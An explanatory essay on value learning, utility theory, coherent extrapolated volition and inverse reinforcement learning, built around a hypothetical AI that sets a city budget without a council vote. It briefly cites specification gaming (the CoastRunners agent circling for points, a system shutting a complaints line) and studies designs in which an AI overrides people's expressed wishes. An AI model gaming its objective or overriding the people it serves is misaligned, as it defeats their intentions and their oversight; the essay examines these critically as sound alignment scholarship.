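# Should an AI that infers a single human utility function guide collective decisions?

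## Utility functions, value learning and the right to decide

Value learning is an approach to AI safety in which a system learns what people want from evidence, instead of pursuing a goal its designers wrote down in advance. The evidence can be people's choices, their answers to questions, or their ratings of the system's earlier work. Many versions represent what the system has learned as a utility function, which gives every outcome a number, so that the better of two options is the one with the higher expected number. Much of the technical work concerns one user and one machine, but the same idea becomes a way of making collective decisions when it is applied to a whole population.

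Suppose a city hands its annual budget to such a system. The system has built a model of what each resident values from several years of survey answers, records of bus and library use, and transcripts of public meetings. Every spring it computes the budget that scores highest across all residents. This year it closes a swimming pool, extends the clinic's opening hours and leaves the roads much as they were. The council no longer votes on the budget. A woman who swam at the pool every morning asks why she should accept this.

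A full answer to her would have to establish four claims:

- Existence: she, like every other resident, has a utility function that captures what she values.
- Inference: the system can work out that function from the evidence it has.
- Combination: the residents' functions combine into a single function for the city, and this budget is the one that scores highest on it.
- Authority: the result binds her, whether or not she agrees with it.

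The authority claim does not follow from the others without further argument, but it can seem to, which makes it the easiest to overlook. Knowing exactly which budget would suit the residents best would not give an economist the right to spend the city's money. An elected council can have that right even though nobody believes it knows anyone's utility function.

The other three claims resemble views in the research literature. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) describe a cluster of views that they call "preferentist". These views hold that people approximately maximise a utility function, that rational agency consists in maximising expected utility, that an AI system serving one person should maximise the satisfaction of that person's preferences, and that a system serving many people should do the same for their aggregate preferences. They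 observe that most approaches to alignment assume at least two of these theses. All four concern how people and machines choose or what a system should aim at, and none concerns who may decide. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) asks both which principles to encode in AI and who has the right to make that choice.

### What a utility function is

If a person can rank a finite list of options from worst to best, with ties allowed, then each option can be given a number so that higher-ranked options get higher numbers. These numbers show only the order of the options, which is not enough to evaluate a budget whose effects are uncertain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives an example. An even chance of outcomes numbered 2 and 4 averages 3, which is higher than the 2.5 average for an even chance of outcomes numbered 0 and 5.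 But if only the order matters, the 5 could just as well be a 10, and then the second gamble has the higher average, at 5.

In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that a person's preferences must meet four conditions, or axioms, for the numbers to mean more than this. The axioms apply to preferences over lotteries, which are options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities.

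*Completeness* means that for any two options, the person likes one at least as much as the other. If she likes each at least as much as the other, she is indifferent. Whether a rational person must have complete preferences depends on what a preference is. If her preferences are simply whatever she chooses, they are automatically complete, since she has to choose something. If they are judgements about which option is better, she may never have formed a judgement about some pairs. The encyclopedia's example is comparing two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty.

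*Transitivity* means that someone who likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, also likes C at least as much as A. The usual defence of transitivity is the "money pump" argument. Someone who trades a car park for a library, trades the library for a pool, and then pays to swap the pool for the original car park ends up with what she had at the start and less money.

*Continuity* means that, given a bad, a middling and a good outcome, some gamble between the bad and the good is exactly as attractive to a person as getting the middling one for certain. Many people object that no odds would get them to stake their lives for $10. The standard reply is that the same people would cross a road to pick up a $10 bill, which carries a small risk of death.

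*Independence* means that if she likes B at least as much as A, she still does when someone mixes each of them, in the same proportion, with some third option. This is the axiom people are best known for breaking. In a version of a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais, a draw from a hundred tickets decides the prize. Many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a draw in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. Yet many of the same people prefer 33 tickets paying $2,500 to 34 tickets paying $2,400. Written in utilities, with the common 66 tickets cancelled, the first preference requires

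$$0.34\,u(2400) > 0.33\,u(2500) + 0.01\,u(0)$$

and the second requires the opposite inequality. No function $u$ delivers both.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function $u$ over outcomes such that she always ranks lotteries by their expected utility. A lottery's expected utility is the sum of each possible outcome's probability times its utility, $EU(L) = \sum_k p_k\,u(O_k)$. The function only represents her preferences, so she need not have any number in mind or wish to maximise one. The theorem takes the probabilities as given, which they rarely are when a city sets its budget. Leonard Savage's 1954 theory addressed this by adding axioms from which one can derive a person's own degrees of belief together with her utilities.

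We can find the swimmer's utilities by offering her lotteries. Say the city has money for a new car park, a library or a pool, and she likes the car park least and the pool best. We assign 0 to the car park and 1 to the pool. We then offer her a choice between the library for certain and a lottery with some chance of the pool and otherwise the car park, and adjust that chance until she no longer minds which she gets. If that happens at 60 per cent, her utility for the library is 0.6.

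The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary, however. If we instead assign 20 to the car park and 70 to the pool, the library scores 50, and every comparison stays the same. The library still scores higher than an even chance of pool or car park, by 0.6 to 0.5 on the old scale and 50 to 45 on the new one. The step from car park to library is still one and a half times the step from library to pool. Her preferences therefore determine the relative sizes of the steps, but not the zero point or the size of the unit, which are arbitrary, much as they are in Celsius and Fahrenheit. In symbols, if $u$ represents her preferences, so does $au + b$ for any positive $a$ and any $b$.

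This freedom is harmless for one person, but not when her utilities are combined with someone else's. Her neighbour drives everywhere, and his utilities are 1 for the car park, 0.6 for the library and 0 for the pool. Adding the two sets of numbers gives the library 1.2 and each of the others 1, so the library wins. Multiplying his numbers by ten doesn't change either person's preferences, but the car park then wins with 10 against 6.6 for the library.

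To choose between these sums, someone has to make an interpersonal comparison, a judgement that one person gains more from something than another loses. The theorem provides no basis for this judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two people who have identical preferences over every lottery, even though the options range from living hell to a dream come true for one and from bad to quite bad for the other. So when a proposal adds up the residents' functions, written $u_i$ for resident $i$, to get a function $W$ for the city, as in the economist John Harsanyi's theorem, the relative weights have to come from somewhere else.

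### From written goals to learned ones

Early warnings about machine goals concerned their wording. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, wrote in 1960 that people had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Gabriel retells two cases that show how hard this is. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and his wish was granted literally. An artificial agent trained to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. Similarly, a city's system instructed to minimise complaints might shut down the complaints line. Adding more instructions is of limited help, because the outcome that best satisfies an almost correct goal can still be disastrous by the standard of the correct one.

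Greater intelligence does not obviously fix this. In *The Value Learning Problem*, a 2015 report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Soares argued that a superintelligent machine "will act as programmed", and that the program could be a poor match for what people intended. A machine might understand what its designers meant and still pursue what they wrote. He suggested studying systems that learn what to value, for instance from examples that people have labelled. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* likewise argues that because nobody can say concretely what "beneficial behavior" is, designers need some way to build agents that reliably learn it.

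In a later proposal, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), the system first learns a reward function from the user's feedback, a numerical score meant to capture what the user intends. It then learns by trial and error how to act so as to score well. In the city, the first stage would produce a model that scores budgets, and the second would search for the budget with the highest score. A less demanding alternative is to have the machine copy people, but *What is ambitious value learning?* points out that imitation can at best match human performance. Ambitious value learning aims for a utility function that a system far more capable than people could safely maximise.

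The assumption that there is something to maximise remains common. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on value alignment and judged that 87 per cent used utility maximisation, openly or implicitly. They found that 82 per cent used preferences as a stand-in for values, and 79 per cent never defined or described what they meant by values. The 87 per cent figure is probably weaker evidence than it looks, because the team gathered its sample by following citations to four well-known papers, chiefly on training models from human feedback. Maximising a learned score is part of that method, as Smart and colleagues acknowledge. Their annotators also agreed only about three-quarters of the time on whether a paper had defined values. Still, the survey gives little sign that the field examined whether there is something to maximise before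 accepting that there is.

### How "unique true values" can fail

There are at least three reasons why a person might not have exactly one set of true values, even though talk of learning those values implies that they do.

Reflection may not settle the swimmer's values. Her present opinions rest partly on mistakes and partly on never having thought about clinics, so some proposals aim at extrapolated volition, which is what a person or group would want if they knew more and had thought longer. But she might reach one view if she began with the health statistics and a different one if she began by talking to the people who used the pool, with nothing to mark either order as the right one. Or she might keep revising her view. A reader commenting on *Future directions for ambitious value learning*, an overview of research approaches, suggested that much of what people want may be "interim",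 meaning that they want it while they are still working out their real values.

Even if she has settled values, the data may not reveal them. A quantity is identifiable if enough data would fix it uniquely, and a person's utility function may not be identifiable from what they do. *Aggregation*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook on learning from human preferences, gives the example of a smart pantry that records a man eating Doritos whenever they are there. He may prefer them, or he may prefer healthier food and give in to habit. Another thousand bags would fit both explanations equally well. Choosing between them requires an assumption about his planner, the process that turns a person's goals into behaviour, including mistakes.

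Or her values may not form a utility function at all. In terms of the theorem, her considered preferences would then break one of the axioms, and she would stand by them anyway. Suppose she cannot rank the pool against the clinic. If she were indifferent, a slightly better pool would tip the balance. If she still cannot rank them after the pool improves a little, completeness fails. Philosophers call such values incommensurable. If instead she holds that the city may not force a family from its home at any probability, however small, for any gain in convenience to others, continuity fails. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that people often construct their preferences from reasons and values, so the ranking a system tries to infer may not exist until somebody asks for it. A survey that forces a choice would hide all of this, because it would record a preference whether or not she had one.

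### Adviser, representative, ruler

Learning from people also leaves open whom to learn from. Gabriel notes that designers must still choose the data and decide, for instance, whether to include the behaviour of manifestly unethical people. He adds that no study of what people do or believe can by itself establish what anyone ought to do, since people could be mistaken. In the city, choosing the data partly means deciding whose values count. Children, for example, cannot vote but use the pool, and thousands of people may work in the city but live outside it.

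How much these choices matter depends on the system's role. As an adviser, it publishes a budget with the reasons for it, and the council decides. Because the council can ignore the system, nobody needs to claim that it has authority, and a mistake about what residents value does the same damage as bad advice.

A representative acts for someone within a procedure that other people run. For example, each resident of a city might have an AI system that votes for her in budget referendums, based on its best model of what she wants, until she withdraws her permission. Counting the votes then combines the residents' preferences, so nobody has to construct a utility function for the city. Each resident needs some assurance that the system models her preferences accurately, and a working way to dismiss it.

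When the system is a ruler, its decisions take effect without anyone's approval, which is the arrangement the swimmer was complaining about. Such a system needs legitimate authority, meaning a right to make decisions that bind others. This right is different from the power to make those decisions or the knowledge to make them well. One question in the 2026 dispute over handing government to AI is whether an AI system could have such a right.

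A system can officially be an adviser and still do most of what a ruler does. This would be the case if the council kept its formal vote, but had passed every budget the system proposed over ten years and had let go the staff who could have checked them.

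## Coherent extrapolated volition

Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, is a proposal for what a superintelligent machine should do on behalf of everyone alive. The machine would extrapolate each person's volition and act only where the results agree. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute that became MIRI, set out the idea in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He set aside the technical problem of controlling such a machine and asked what purpose it should serve once someone could control it.

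Yudkowsky began with an example in which Fred wants a diamond and must choose between two boxes. Fred guesses box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky would say that Fred's decision is box A but his volition is box B, because he would choose B if he knew where the diamond was. Giving Fred box A because he asked for it would not help him.

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) applies this reasoning to all of humanity and to questions much harder than where a diamond is. If the machine ran the swimmer's city, it would rule her without simply accepting her own account of what she wants.

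### From individual minds to a common wish

The machine first builds a model of each person's mind, detailed enough to predict how that person would respond to new facts and arguments. It might work from a complete readout of the brain or from something cruder. Yudkowsky thought nobody could write such a procedure as an ordinary program, so an already generally intelligent AI would have to learn it.

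The machine then changes each model and works out what the modelled person would come to want. It replaces false beliefs with true ones, gives the person more time and ability to think, and makes them more like the person they wish they were. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says that Steve is a danger to others. Fred's model shows that his real motive is hatred, that he believes hatred never justifies killing, and that with less hatred he would be horrified by his plan. His extrapolated volition therefore does not include the killing. Finally, the modelled people have to grow up together, arguing and influencing each other, because nobody's values develop in isolation.

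The next step is to look for coherence, which Yudkowsky defined as strong agreement among many extrapolated volitions with no strong disagreement. This differs from a majority vote because a strong, clear preference among 10 per cent of people might cancel a mild, confused preference among another 60 per cent.

The machine acts only to the extent that people's extrapolated wishes agree. Preventing something takes less agreement than bringing something about, and steering towards a very specific future takes the most. In Yudkowsky's example, there is an 80 per cent chance that our far wiser selves will prize cheesecake for reasons we cannot follow. That is a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes, but not to fill people's lives with cheesecake now.

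How far to trust an extrapolation depends on what Yudkowsky called spread, muddle and distance. *Spread* is unpredictability. The swimmer's volition about the pool has a lot of spread if her wanting it in ten years depends on her still living nearby, which nobody can predict. *Muddle* is self-contradiction. She is muddled if she would resent losing the pool to pay for the clinic, but equally resent the clinic's short hours if the city kept the pool.

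*Distance* measures how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to her as she is now. At a short distance, she would agree as soon as she heard the explanation. At a medium distance, she would need long education and argument, after which the answer would seem obvious. At a long distance, she would find it incomprehensible. As any of the three quantities increases, the case for acting weakens, and it weakens much faster when the wish is "do this" than when it is "don't do that".

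Yudkowsky gave no formula for any of the steps. He called them ad hoc and expected to replace them with something more principled. They therefore describe what a procedure should achieve, but an engineer could not yet compute anything from them.

Coherent extrapolated volition requires a person to have a utility function only at the end of the process, after reflection has turned their tangled drives into wishes orderly enough for a machine to act on. It doesn't assume that they have one today, and Yudkowsky wrote that human psychology "doesn't run on utility functions".

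### Why not write the values in directly?

Yudkowsky objected to giving the machine a list of good principles instead, because any such list leaves things out. He pictured a utility function as a sum of components, $U_1 + U_2 + \dots + U_{245}$, and a designer who copies rough versions of the first ten. A powerful machine that maximised those ten would disregard the other 235, so it might keep everyone safe but take away their liberty.

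Even a complete list of people's current values could be mistaken. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account that Yudkowsky helped write, uses the hypothetical example of ancient Greeks programming a superintelligence. If they had programmed in their own values, it would have pursued glorious deaths in battle forever. They would have done better to specify a procedure that could find their errors, and people today may be in the same position.

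Yudkowsky also wanted to avoid giving people a reason to fight over the AI. He asked what advice he would give to al-Qaeda programmers who were building a superintelligence and feared getting it wrong. He would not want them to program in their own values, so he concluded that he should not program in his. Each side could accept a procedure that extrapolates everyone's volition, because each expects the result to support its own views.

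This argument is weaker than it looks. One reader of the Arbital account objected that giving every living person equal weight massively reduces the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator, which makes it a poor way to secure the cooperation of the people who could stop the project. Who should have standing is also disputed, and "everyone now alive" is only one possible answer.

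Yudkowsky refused to write rights into the design, as he had with other values. He said that if he wrote down ten inalienable rights, he would get at least three wrong. He accepted that the design therefore does not prevent an extrapolated 80 per cent of humanity from voting to disenfranchise the other 20 per cent.

### The safeguards

When spread and muddle grow too large, the machine must not guess. It leaves the problem pending and calls a programmer, or it shuts down in an orderly way. The machine can also replace itself, because Yudkowsky described CEV as an "initial dynamic", a first procedure for finding out what procedure people would want next. If the extrapolation shows that people would reject being extrapolated at all, the machine turns itself into something they would prefer or switches itself off.

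As a last check, Yudkowsky considered having one person, whom he called the Last Judge, look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. Programmers could stop the machine but not adjust its output, and he would allow them perhaps three attempts before concluding that they were incompetent.

Yudkowsky was unsure about having a Last Judge, who could veto the result, because a good outcome may look terrible to someone from an earlier time. Most Americans of 1800, including abolitionists, would have recoiled from parts of American life in 2000. A judge might therefore veto moral progress, but without one, people would have to trust a procedure that nobody has seen work.

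None of these safeguards gives the swimmer a say as she is now. Yudkowsky wrote that in everyday life, a person helping a friend should stop extrapolating when the friend would no longer readily agree. If the friend, Fred in his example, has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". His reasons were that people extrapolate badly and are too fond of running other people's lives. A good enough machine might have neither fault, and he exempted it from the rule, saying little more than that genies and humans need different precautions.

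He also thought a CEV should not argue with people or show them its reasoning, because they ought to invent their own philosophies. He wrote that it would have "no moral authority". If such a machine closed the pool, the swimmer would get no explanation, and the machine's designer would not claim she ought to accept the decision.

### What became of the proposal

Within two days of publishing his 2004 essay on CEV, Yudkowsky decided that he had mixed up two purposes, an initial procedure for finding out what people want and a pleasant arrangement for them to live under. He called the essay obsolete for that reason but kept the initial procedure. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* reports that he considered CEV itself obsolete almost as soon as he had published it, which is a broader claim than the 2004 text supports.

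However, the correction removed some of the caution that made the original version reassuring. He now thought the rules about how much agreement an action needs belonged mainly to the pleasant arrangement, because a first procedure that required too much agreement could never improve itself.

Nick Bostrom discussed CEV in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* as an indirect way to specify a machine's goal. He pointed out that the proposal leaves some choices open, including whose volition to extrapolate, and that a machine that extrapolated only human volition might treat animals and digital minds ungenerously. He also considered a machine that works out what is morally right and does it, and a combination of the two proposals in which the machine follows CEV unless doing so is morally impermissible.

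Yudkowsky's later position is more guarded. According to Arbital, CEV is what an ideal designer would do with a superintelligence that could be trusted with any goal, however complicated. It is far too hard for a first attempt, because the machine would act autonomously and without limit, and because even "know more" is a difficult and value-laden instruction. On this view, the first advanced AI should carry out some limited task, and people could agree in advance to try CEV afterwards.

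The same account adds a check in case most people's extrapolated volitions are selfish. The machine would extrapolate everyone's volition, then extrapolate the volition of only the project's contributors and use it to approve or reject the first result. After a rejection, the machine would extrapolate everyone again, leaving out any part of them that would ignore other people's welfare if it had unchecked power. The new result would go through the same test, and a second rejection would shut the machine down. This protects minorities better than the 2004 design, but it gives the project's contributors a veto that nobody else has. In 2004 Yudkowsky insisted that the programmers deserved no larger vote than anyone else.

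In 2023 he accepted a more technical objection from Thomas Cederborg. It concerned a "parliament", Bostrom's idea for combining conflicting views, in which delegates bargain and can spend more of their limited influence on what they care about most. In the original version, a delegate picked at random becomes dictator if the bargaining fails. Suppose 1 per cent of delegates sincerely want everyone else to suffer, and the hell they would create is 100 times as bad as the best future is good. If the other 99 per cent all want that best future, the lottery for dictator is worth

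$$0.99 \times 1 - 0.01 \times 100 = -0.01$$

to each of them. An empty universe, at 0, is better. The 99 per cent would therefore give up every resource in return for a promise of no harm. Yudkowsky agreed that this rules out the random dictator as a starting point, and added that CEV probably wasn't something for humans of ordinary intelligence to attempt anyway.

CEV's inventor still defends it, but as an ideal for a machine that people know how to align perfectly. Other writers have altered the idea. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* (Muehlhauser and Williamson, 2013) applies it to a single person. Krzysztof Sołoducha has proposed a "clustered" version that keeps the moral preferences of different cultural groups separate.

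### Does one person's reflection settle?

CEV starts from individual people, so reflection must first give each of them a reasonably definite answer. Philosophers were debating whether it could before 2004. *Ideal-adviser theories* hold that what is good for a person is what a fully informed version of her would want for her. An adviser with no stable opinion is a problem for these theories and for CEV, even though CEV needs only a usable guide for a machine, not an account of what a person's good is. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, called the approach unworkable. Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, questioned the ideal of a "birds-eye point of view" from which a person could survey all the lives open to her.

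Full information seems to require experience, since reading about life in a monastery does not tell someone what it is like to live there. But if the adviser lives her possible lives one after another, the earlier ones affect how she experiences the later ones. After forty years as a sailor, for example, she cannot see the sea for the first time. She could forget each life before starting the next, but she would have to recover all the memories at once to compare them. Rosati doubted that any single standpoint would allow this comparison. What a person can appreciate depends on her character, and there may be no character that can appreciate every life.

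A small model shows how order alone can change the verdict. Let $w$ be the weight the swimmer gives to the pool and $1-w$ the weight she gives to the clinic, starting at $w = 0.5$. Her reflection consists of one year spent among the pool's regulars and one year spent among the clinic's patients. Suppose each year moves her weight half of the remaining way towards whatever she has been living with:

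- Pool first: $0.5 \to 0.75 \to 0.375$
- Clinic first: $0.5 \to 0.25 \to 0.625$

In both cases the woman has had the same two experiences and believes nothing false, but in the first she would close the pool to save the clinic and in the second she would do the opposite. Further reflection of this kind doesn't help, because if she keeps alternating, her weight ends up swinging between one third and two thirds forever.

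The numbers are invented, and real people may be less impressionable. The order in which she learns facts need not, in principle, affect her conclusion, even though the order of her experiences can. If she learns the pool's repair bill and the clinic's waiting times, and updates her beliefs by the rules of probability, she multiplies her prior odds by the strength of each piece of evidence, and the product is the same in either order. CEV involves both more knowledge and more experience, since Yudkowsky's idea of extrapolation included seeing what a person's opinion would be after fifty years of growing up.

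Yudkowsky noticed the problem in 2004, when he wrote that different educations would probably lead Fred to design different AIs. In his terms, the swimmer's volition about the pool has "spread", and the machine should leave the matter open.

In the online discussion of Muehlhauser and Williamson's article, a commenter who calls himself Eliezer, evidently Yudkowsky, gives a fuller reply. He says that if he became addicted to heroin, he would think heroin an excellent idea, but that this is no reason to give him any now. The machine should use a person's present values to evaluate the lives she might lead, instead of adopting the values she would have after leading them. This would remove the order effect from the example, because the swimmer would no longer have to live through either year. But her present values may not cover lives she cannot yet imagine, and he conceded that his reply mostly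 moves the difficulty into the problem of constructing the volition.

Muehlhauser and Williamson themselves suggested extrapolating many versions of the person along different paths and letting them vote and trade in a parliament. One reader asked why a parliament should be acceptable inside one person if nobody accepts it as the final answer between people. Rosati cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard's related view that comparing utilities is as much a problem within a life as between lives. Averaging the swimmer's two verdicts shows the difficulty, since the result is exactly 0.5, where she started.

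Sobel also worried, in a passage that the philosopher Murphy (1999) quotes, that the limitations removed by full information "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value" things as we do. An adviser who has lived every life may care nothing for the company of the same six people at seven in the morning. Sobel suggested that such an adviser, used to perfection, might judge the ordinary person better off dead. Yudkowsky replied that this confuses the adviser's loss with the person's. People typically feel losses 2 to 2.5 times as strongly as equal gains, and a properly constructed adviser would not count an ordinary life as a loss from its own position. This reply seems right about the advice to die, but it doesn't address the broader worry that a fully informed adviser may not value what the person values.

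### Do different people's reflections meet?

Even if reflection leads each person to stable preferences, those preferences may differ from person to person. In *Aggregating Moral Preferences*, Adler (2016) raises this problem for theories that define moral facts by the preferences of a community of ideal advisers. If the advisers can rank the options differently, the theory also needs a rule for combining their rankings.

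There is a reasonable case for expecting people's extrapolated wishes to agree a good deal. Humans share a biology, and with it most of their emotions, so they rarely notice how much they take for granted in each other. Many disputes that look moral also rest on factual error. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences, and better information would bring them to agree. Yudkowsky also argued that when people's wishes are added together, those of Israelis who hate Palestinians and Palestinians who hate Israelis cancel because they are opposed, while those of people who wished everyone well, such as Gandhi and Martin Luther King, add up.

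Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, grants much of this and still expects people to diverge. People today agree about health, wealth and autonomy partly because these are useful for almost any purpose. That agreement may break down once technology provides all of these and people turn to what they want for its own sake. For example, a life designed for the most intense pleasure might contain hardly any preferences, which would be a disaster for someone who thinks a good life consists in satisfying them.

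People also have reasons to conform. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890, under pressure from the US government and after its president reported a revelation. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. Agreement that comes from such pressure is weak evidence of what people would conclude if they reflected freely.

People have hardly begun to reflect, and their values may move further apart as they continue. The essay compares reflection to a walk that is at least partly random. Two walkers who set off from the same spot are still close after 10 metres, but they may be very far apart after 100 miles. In the simplest random walk, the typical distance between them grows with the square root of the number of steps, so reflecting a hundred times longer would leave people ten times further apart. This assumes that nothing draws them together. Yudkowsky hoped for a "niceness attractor", a region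 of kinder values towards which most people would move as they grew wiser. Nobody has evidence that could settle which picture is right, because nobody has observed a person reflecting for many centuries.

If objective moral truths exist, people's views might converge on them after reflection. Forethought's essay argues that the truth could strike most people as alien, so they might avoid learning it or learn it and not care. If there are no such truths, reflection leaves too many choices open. People must decide how far to depart from their first intuitions, which arguments to find persuasive and whether consistency matters. Even two people who became classical utilitarians would have to agree about which experiences are best, including experiences nobody has ever had.

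Not all of these arguments count against CEV. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask whether people would converge on the correct view and be motivated to act on it. CEV doesn't need people to act on their reflections, because the machine does that for them. It also doesn't need agreement about the best possible future. Their companion essay, *No Easy Eutopia*, argues that only a narrow range of futures captures most of the achievable value, so small disagreements matter a lot for their purposes. Yudkowsky guessed that people would want only emergency first aid for civilisation, and it is much easier to get agreement that humanity should not die out. But MacAskill and Moorhouse also suspect that many people would see their idealised selves as undesirably alien. This is a serious problem for CEV, because the machine would act on those selves' wishes anyway.

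Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) offer a more sweeping rejection in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*. They argue that much thinking about alignment, including CEV, rests on an "Axiom of Rational Convergence", the assumption that rational agents with enough time, information and freedom from bias would arrive at a single correct set of beliefs and values. They compare it to Euclid's parallel axiom, which mathematicians can replace to get a different but consistent geometry. They suggest that dropping the convergence axiom similarly gives a different but workable approach to AI safety.

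Leibo and colleagues point out that many disagreements outlast education, information and time to think. Some societies think a fair division means equal shares, while others divide by need, effort or rank. None of them is obviously making a mistake that a longer conversation would correct. Leibo and colleagues also warn that trying to implement one vision could become coercive, because it treats views that don't fit the chosen model of rationality as illegitimate. They prefer to ask how people who continue to disagree can live together, and they look to institutions to manage conflict.

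The evidence is suggestive but indirect. A few more years of schooling are very different from centuries of thought with every fact available, so persistent disagreement today cannot show that extrapolated volitions would differ. CEV also does not need the axiom in full. Yudkowsky thought it "quite unlikely" that everyone would arrive at a grand unifying moral theory, and he looked only for whatever agreement there was. A stronger objection is that CEV gives the extrapolated wish precedence over the expressed one. Such a system gives the swimmer's complaint some weight, but can override it if it predicts that she would come to regret complaining.

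MacAskill and Moorhouse put more hope in compromise than in convergence. Someone who cares strongly about littering might agree to recycle if a neighbour who cares about recycling stops dropping litter, and both would then think the world had improved. Similarly, people with ordinary moral views could have the Milky Way while total utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, took the other reachable galaxies. Each group would get nearly everything it wanted without changing its mind. MacAskill had earlier thought that the future, if humanity survives, would on average achieve less than 1 per cent of its possible value, and arguments like these helped raise his estimate to between 5 and 10 per cent. But trade needs people who have something to offer and can refuse a bad deal, and Cederborg's objection shows that the outcome depends heavily on what happens if they refuse.

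### If nothing coheres

In 2004 Yudkowsky acknowledged that humanity might not want anything in the relevant sense, and said that the machine must not force an answer. It could make a small search, varying how far it extrapolates and doing the calculation in two different orders, and it should stop at the first result that was coherent enough. A longer search would risk manufacturing agreement. If the small search failed, the project would fail too, visibly and without harm.

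Arbital allows for agreement on only some matters. The machine would prevent anyone from turning humanity into paperclips but leave people to choose their own pizza toppings. If it found no agreement even about survival, its designers should suspect and revise their definition of extrapolation. But they should not revise it a dozen times, because the version that finally produced agreement would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were all hidden.

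Residents of a city share one budget, so they cannot each choose their own as they would a pizza topping. If the pool opens on Monday, it opens for everybody. If the swimmer and her neighbour still disagree after reflection, CEV can rule out the budgets that nearly everyone would regret, but it cannot choose among the rest. Arbital advises a host who can bring only one kind of juice to two guests with different tastes to look for one that both like. Failing that, the host should find a juice that one guest likes and the other doesn't mind, and perhaps toss a coin to decide who gets their way. This is sensible advice, but it is an aggregation rule that the guests' reflection did not supply.

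## Inferring one person's utility function from behaviour

Coherent extrapolated volition needs a model of what each person wants, and Yudkowsky left open how to build one. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's goals from their behaviour, is the most developed method for building part of that model.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, programmers supply a reward function that scores each action in each situation, and the system finds the behaviour with the highest total score by trial and error. Such a function is easy to write for chess, where a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. It is much harder to write one for scrambling an egg, let alone for running a city. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning in 2000 to get around this problem. The system watches someone act and looks for the reward function that best explains their actions.

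### From choices to rewards

Say the swimmer goes to either the pool or the gym each morning, and picks the pool nine times out of ten. To learn from this what she wants, the system has to assume something about her planner. The usual assumption is that she is *noisily rational*, meaning that she tends to choose better options but sometimes chooses worse ones. In symbols, the probability that she takes action $a$ in situation $s$ is

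$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\sigma}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')/\sigma}}$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward she can expect from that action, including its later effects, and $\sigma$ measures how random her choices are. A ratio of nine to one means that the pool's $Q$ exceeds the gym's by $\sigma \ln 9$, or about $2.2\sigma$. If she also picks the gym over a run three times out of four, that gap is half as large. Her lapses are therefore informative, because they show how strongly she prefers one thing to another.

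When actions have delayed effects, the system first guesses her reward function and predicts how a noisily rational person with that reward function would behave. It then adjusts the guess until the prediction matches her recorded behaviour.

Economists have estimated models like this, called *dynamic discrete choice* models, since the 1980s. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that economics and inverse reinforcement learning arrived at the same formula but interpret the randomness differently. Economists assume that the swimmer chose the best option every time, and that she went to the gym on the tenth morning for a reason the observer couldn't see, such as a sore shoulder. Under the noisily rational interpretation, the gym visit was a mistake. A machine that used this interpretation would send her to the pool every day, even when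 her shoulder hurt.

Knowing someone's reward function, rather than just copying their habits, can help predict what they would do and how well off they would be if conditions changed. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the rate has varied so little that past data cannot show what a cut would do. Rawat and Rust describe a study that inferred Danish drivers' preferences from how they bought and traded cars, then simulated other tax rates. It found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol would leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions. The system that sets the swimmer's city budget would make the same kind of calculation about everything the city does.

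Even if a person made no mistakes, her behaviour would fit more than one reward function. Doubling every reward changes nothing she does, which is harmless. A less harmless ambiguity appears in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026). However much data a system has from one environment, it can recover the reward only up to an added term of the form

$$\Phi(s) - \beta\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')]$$

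Here $\Phi$ is any function that gives each situation a number, $s'$ is the next situation, and $\beta$ is the weight a person puts on the next period's reward relative to this one's. At each step, the term subtracts an amount from her reward for the situation she is about to reach, then adds back an amount of equal discounted value once she is there. These amounts cancel whatever she does, so they never affect her behaviour.

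The deposit and the refund stop cancelling if the environment changes. Suppose the system has learned a reward in which boarding the number 9 bus includes a deposit on the pool, and the city then reroutes the number 9 to the car park. The system may now steer the passenger on or off the bus for no reason she would recognise. This ambiguity, at least, can in principle be resolved by watching a rational person in enough different environments.

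### Goals and mistakes

People are not rational, however, so a system meant to do better than they do has to identify their mistakes. Say the swimmer keeps forgetting to renew her season ticket and pays the higher daily price. A system that copies her will also fail to renew it, and one that treats all her behaviour as rational will infer that she likes paying more. To help her, a system has to infer that she wants to swim cheaply and that forgetting the ticket is a mistake.

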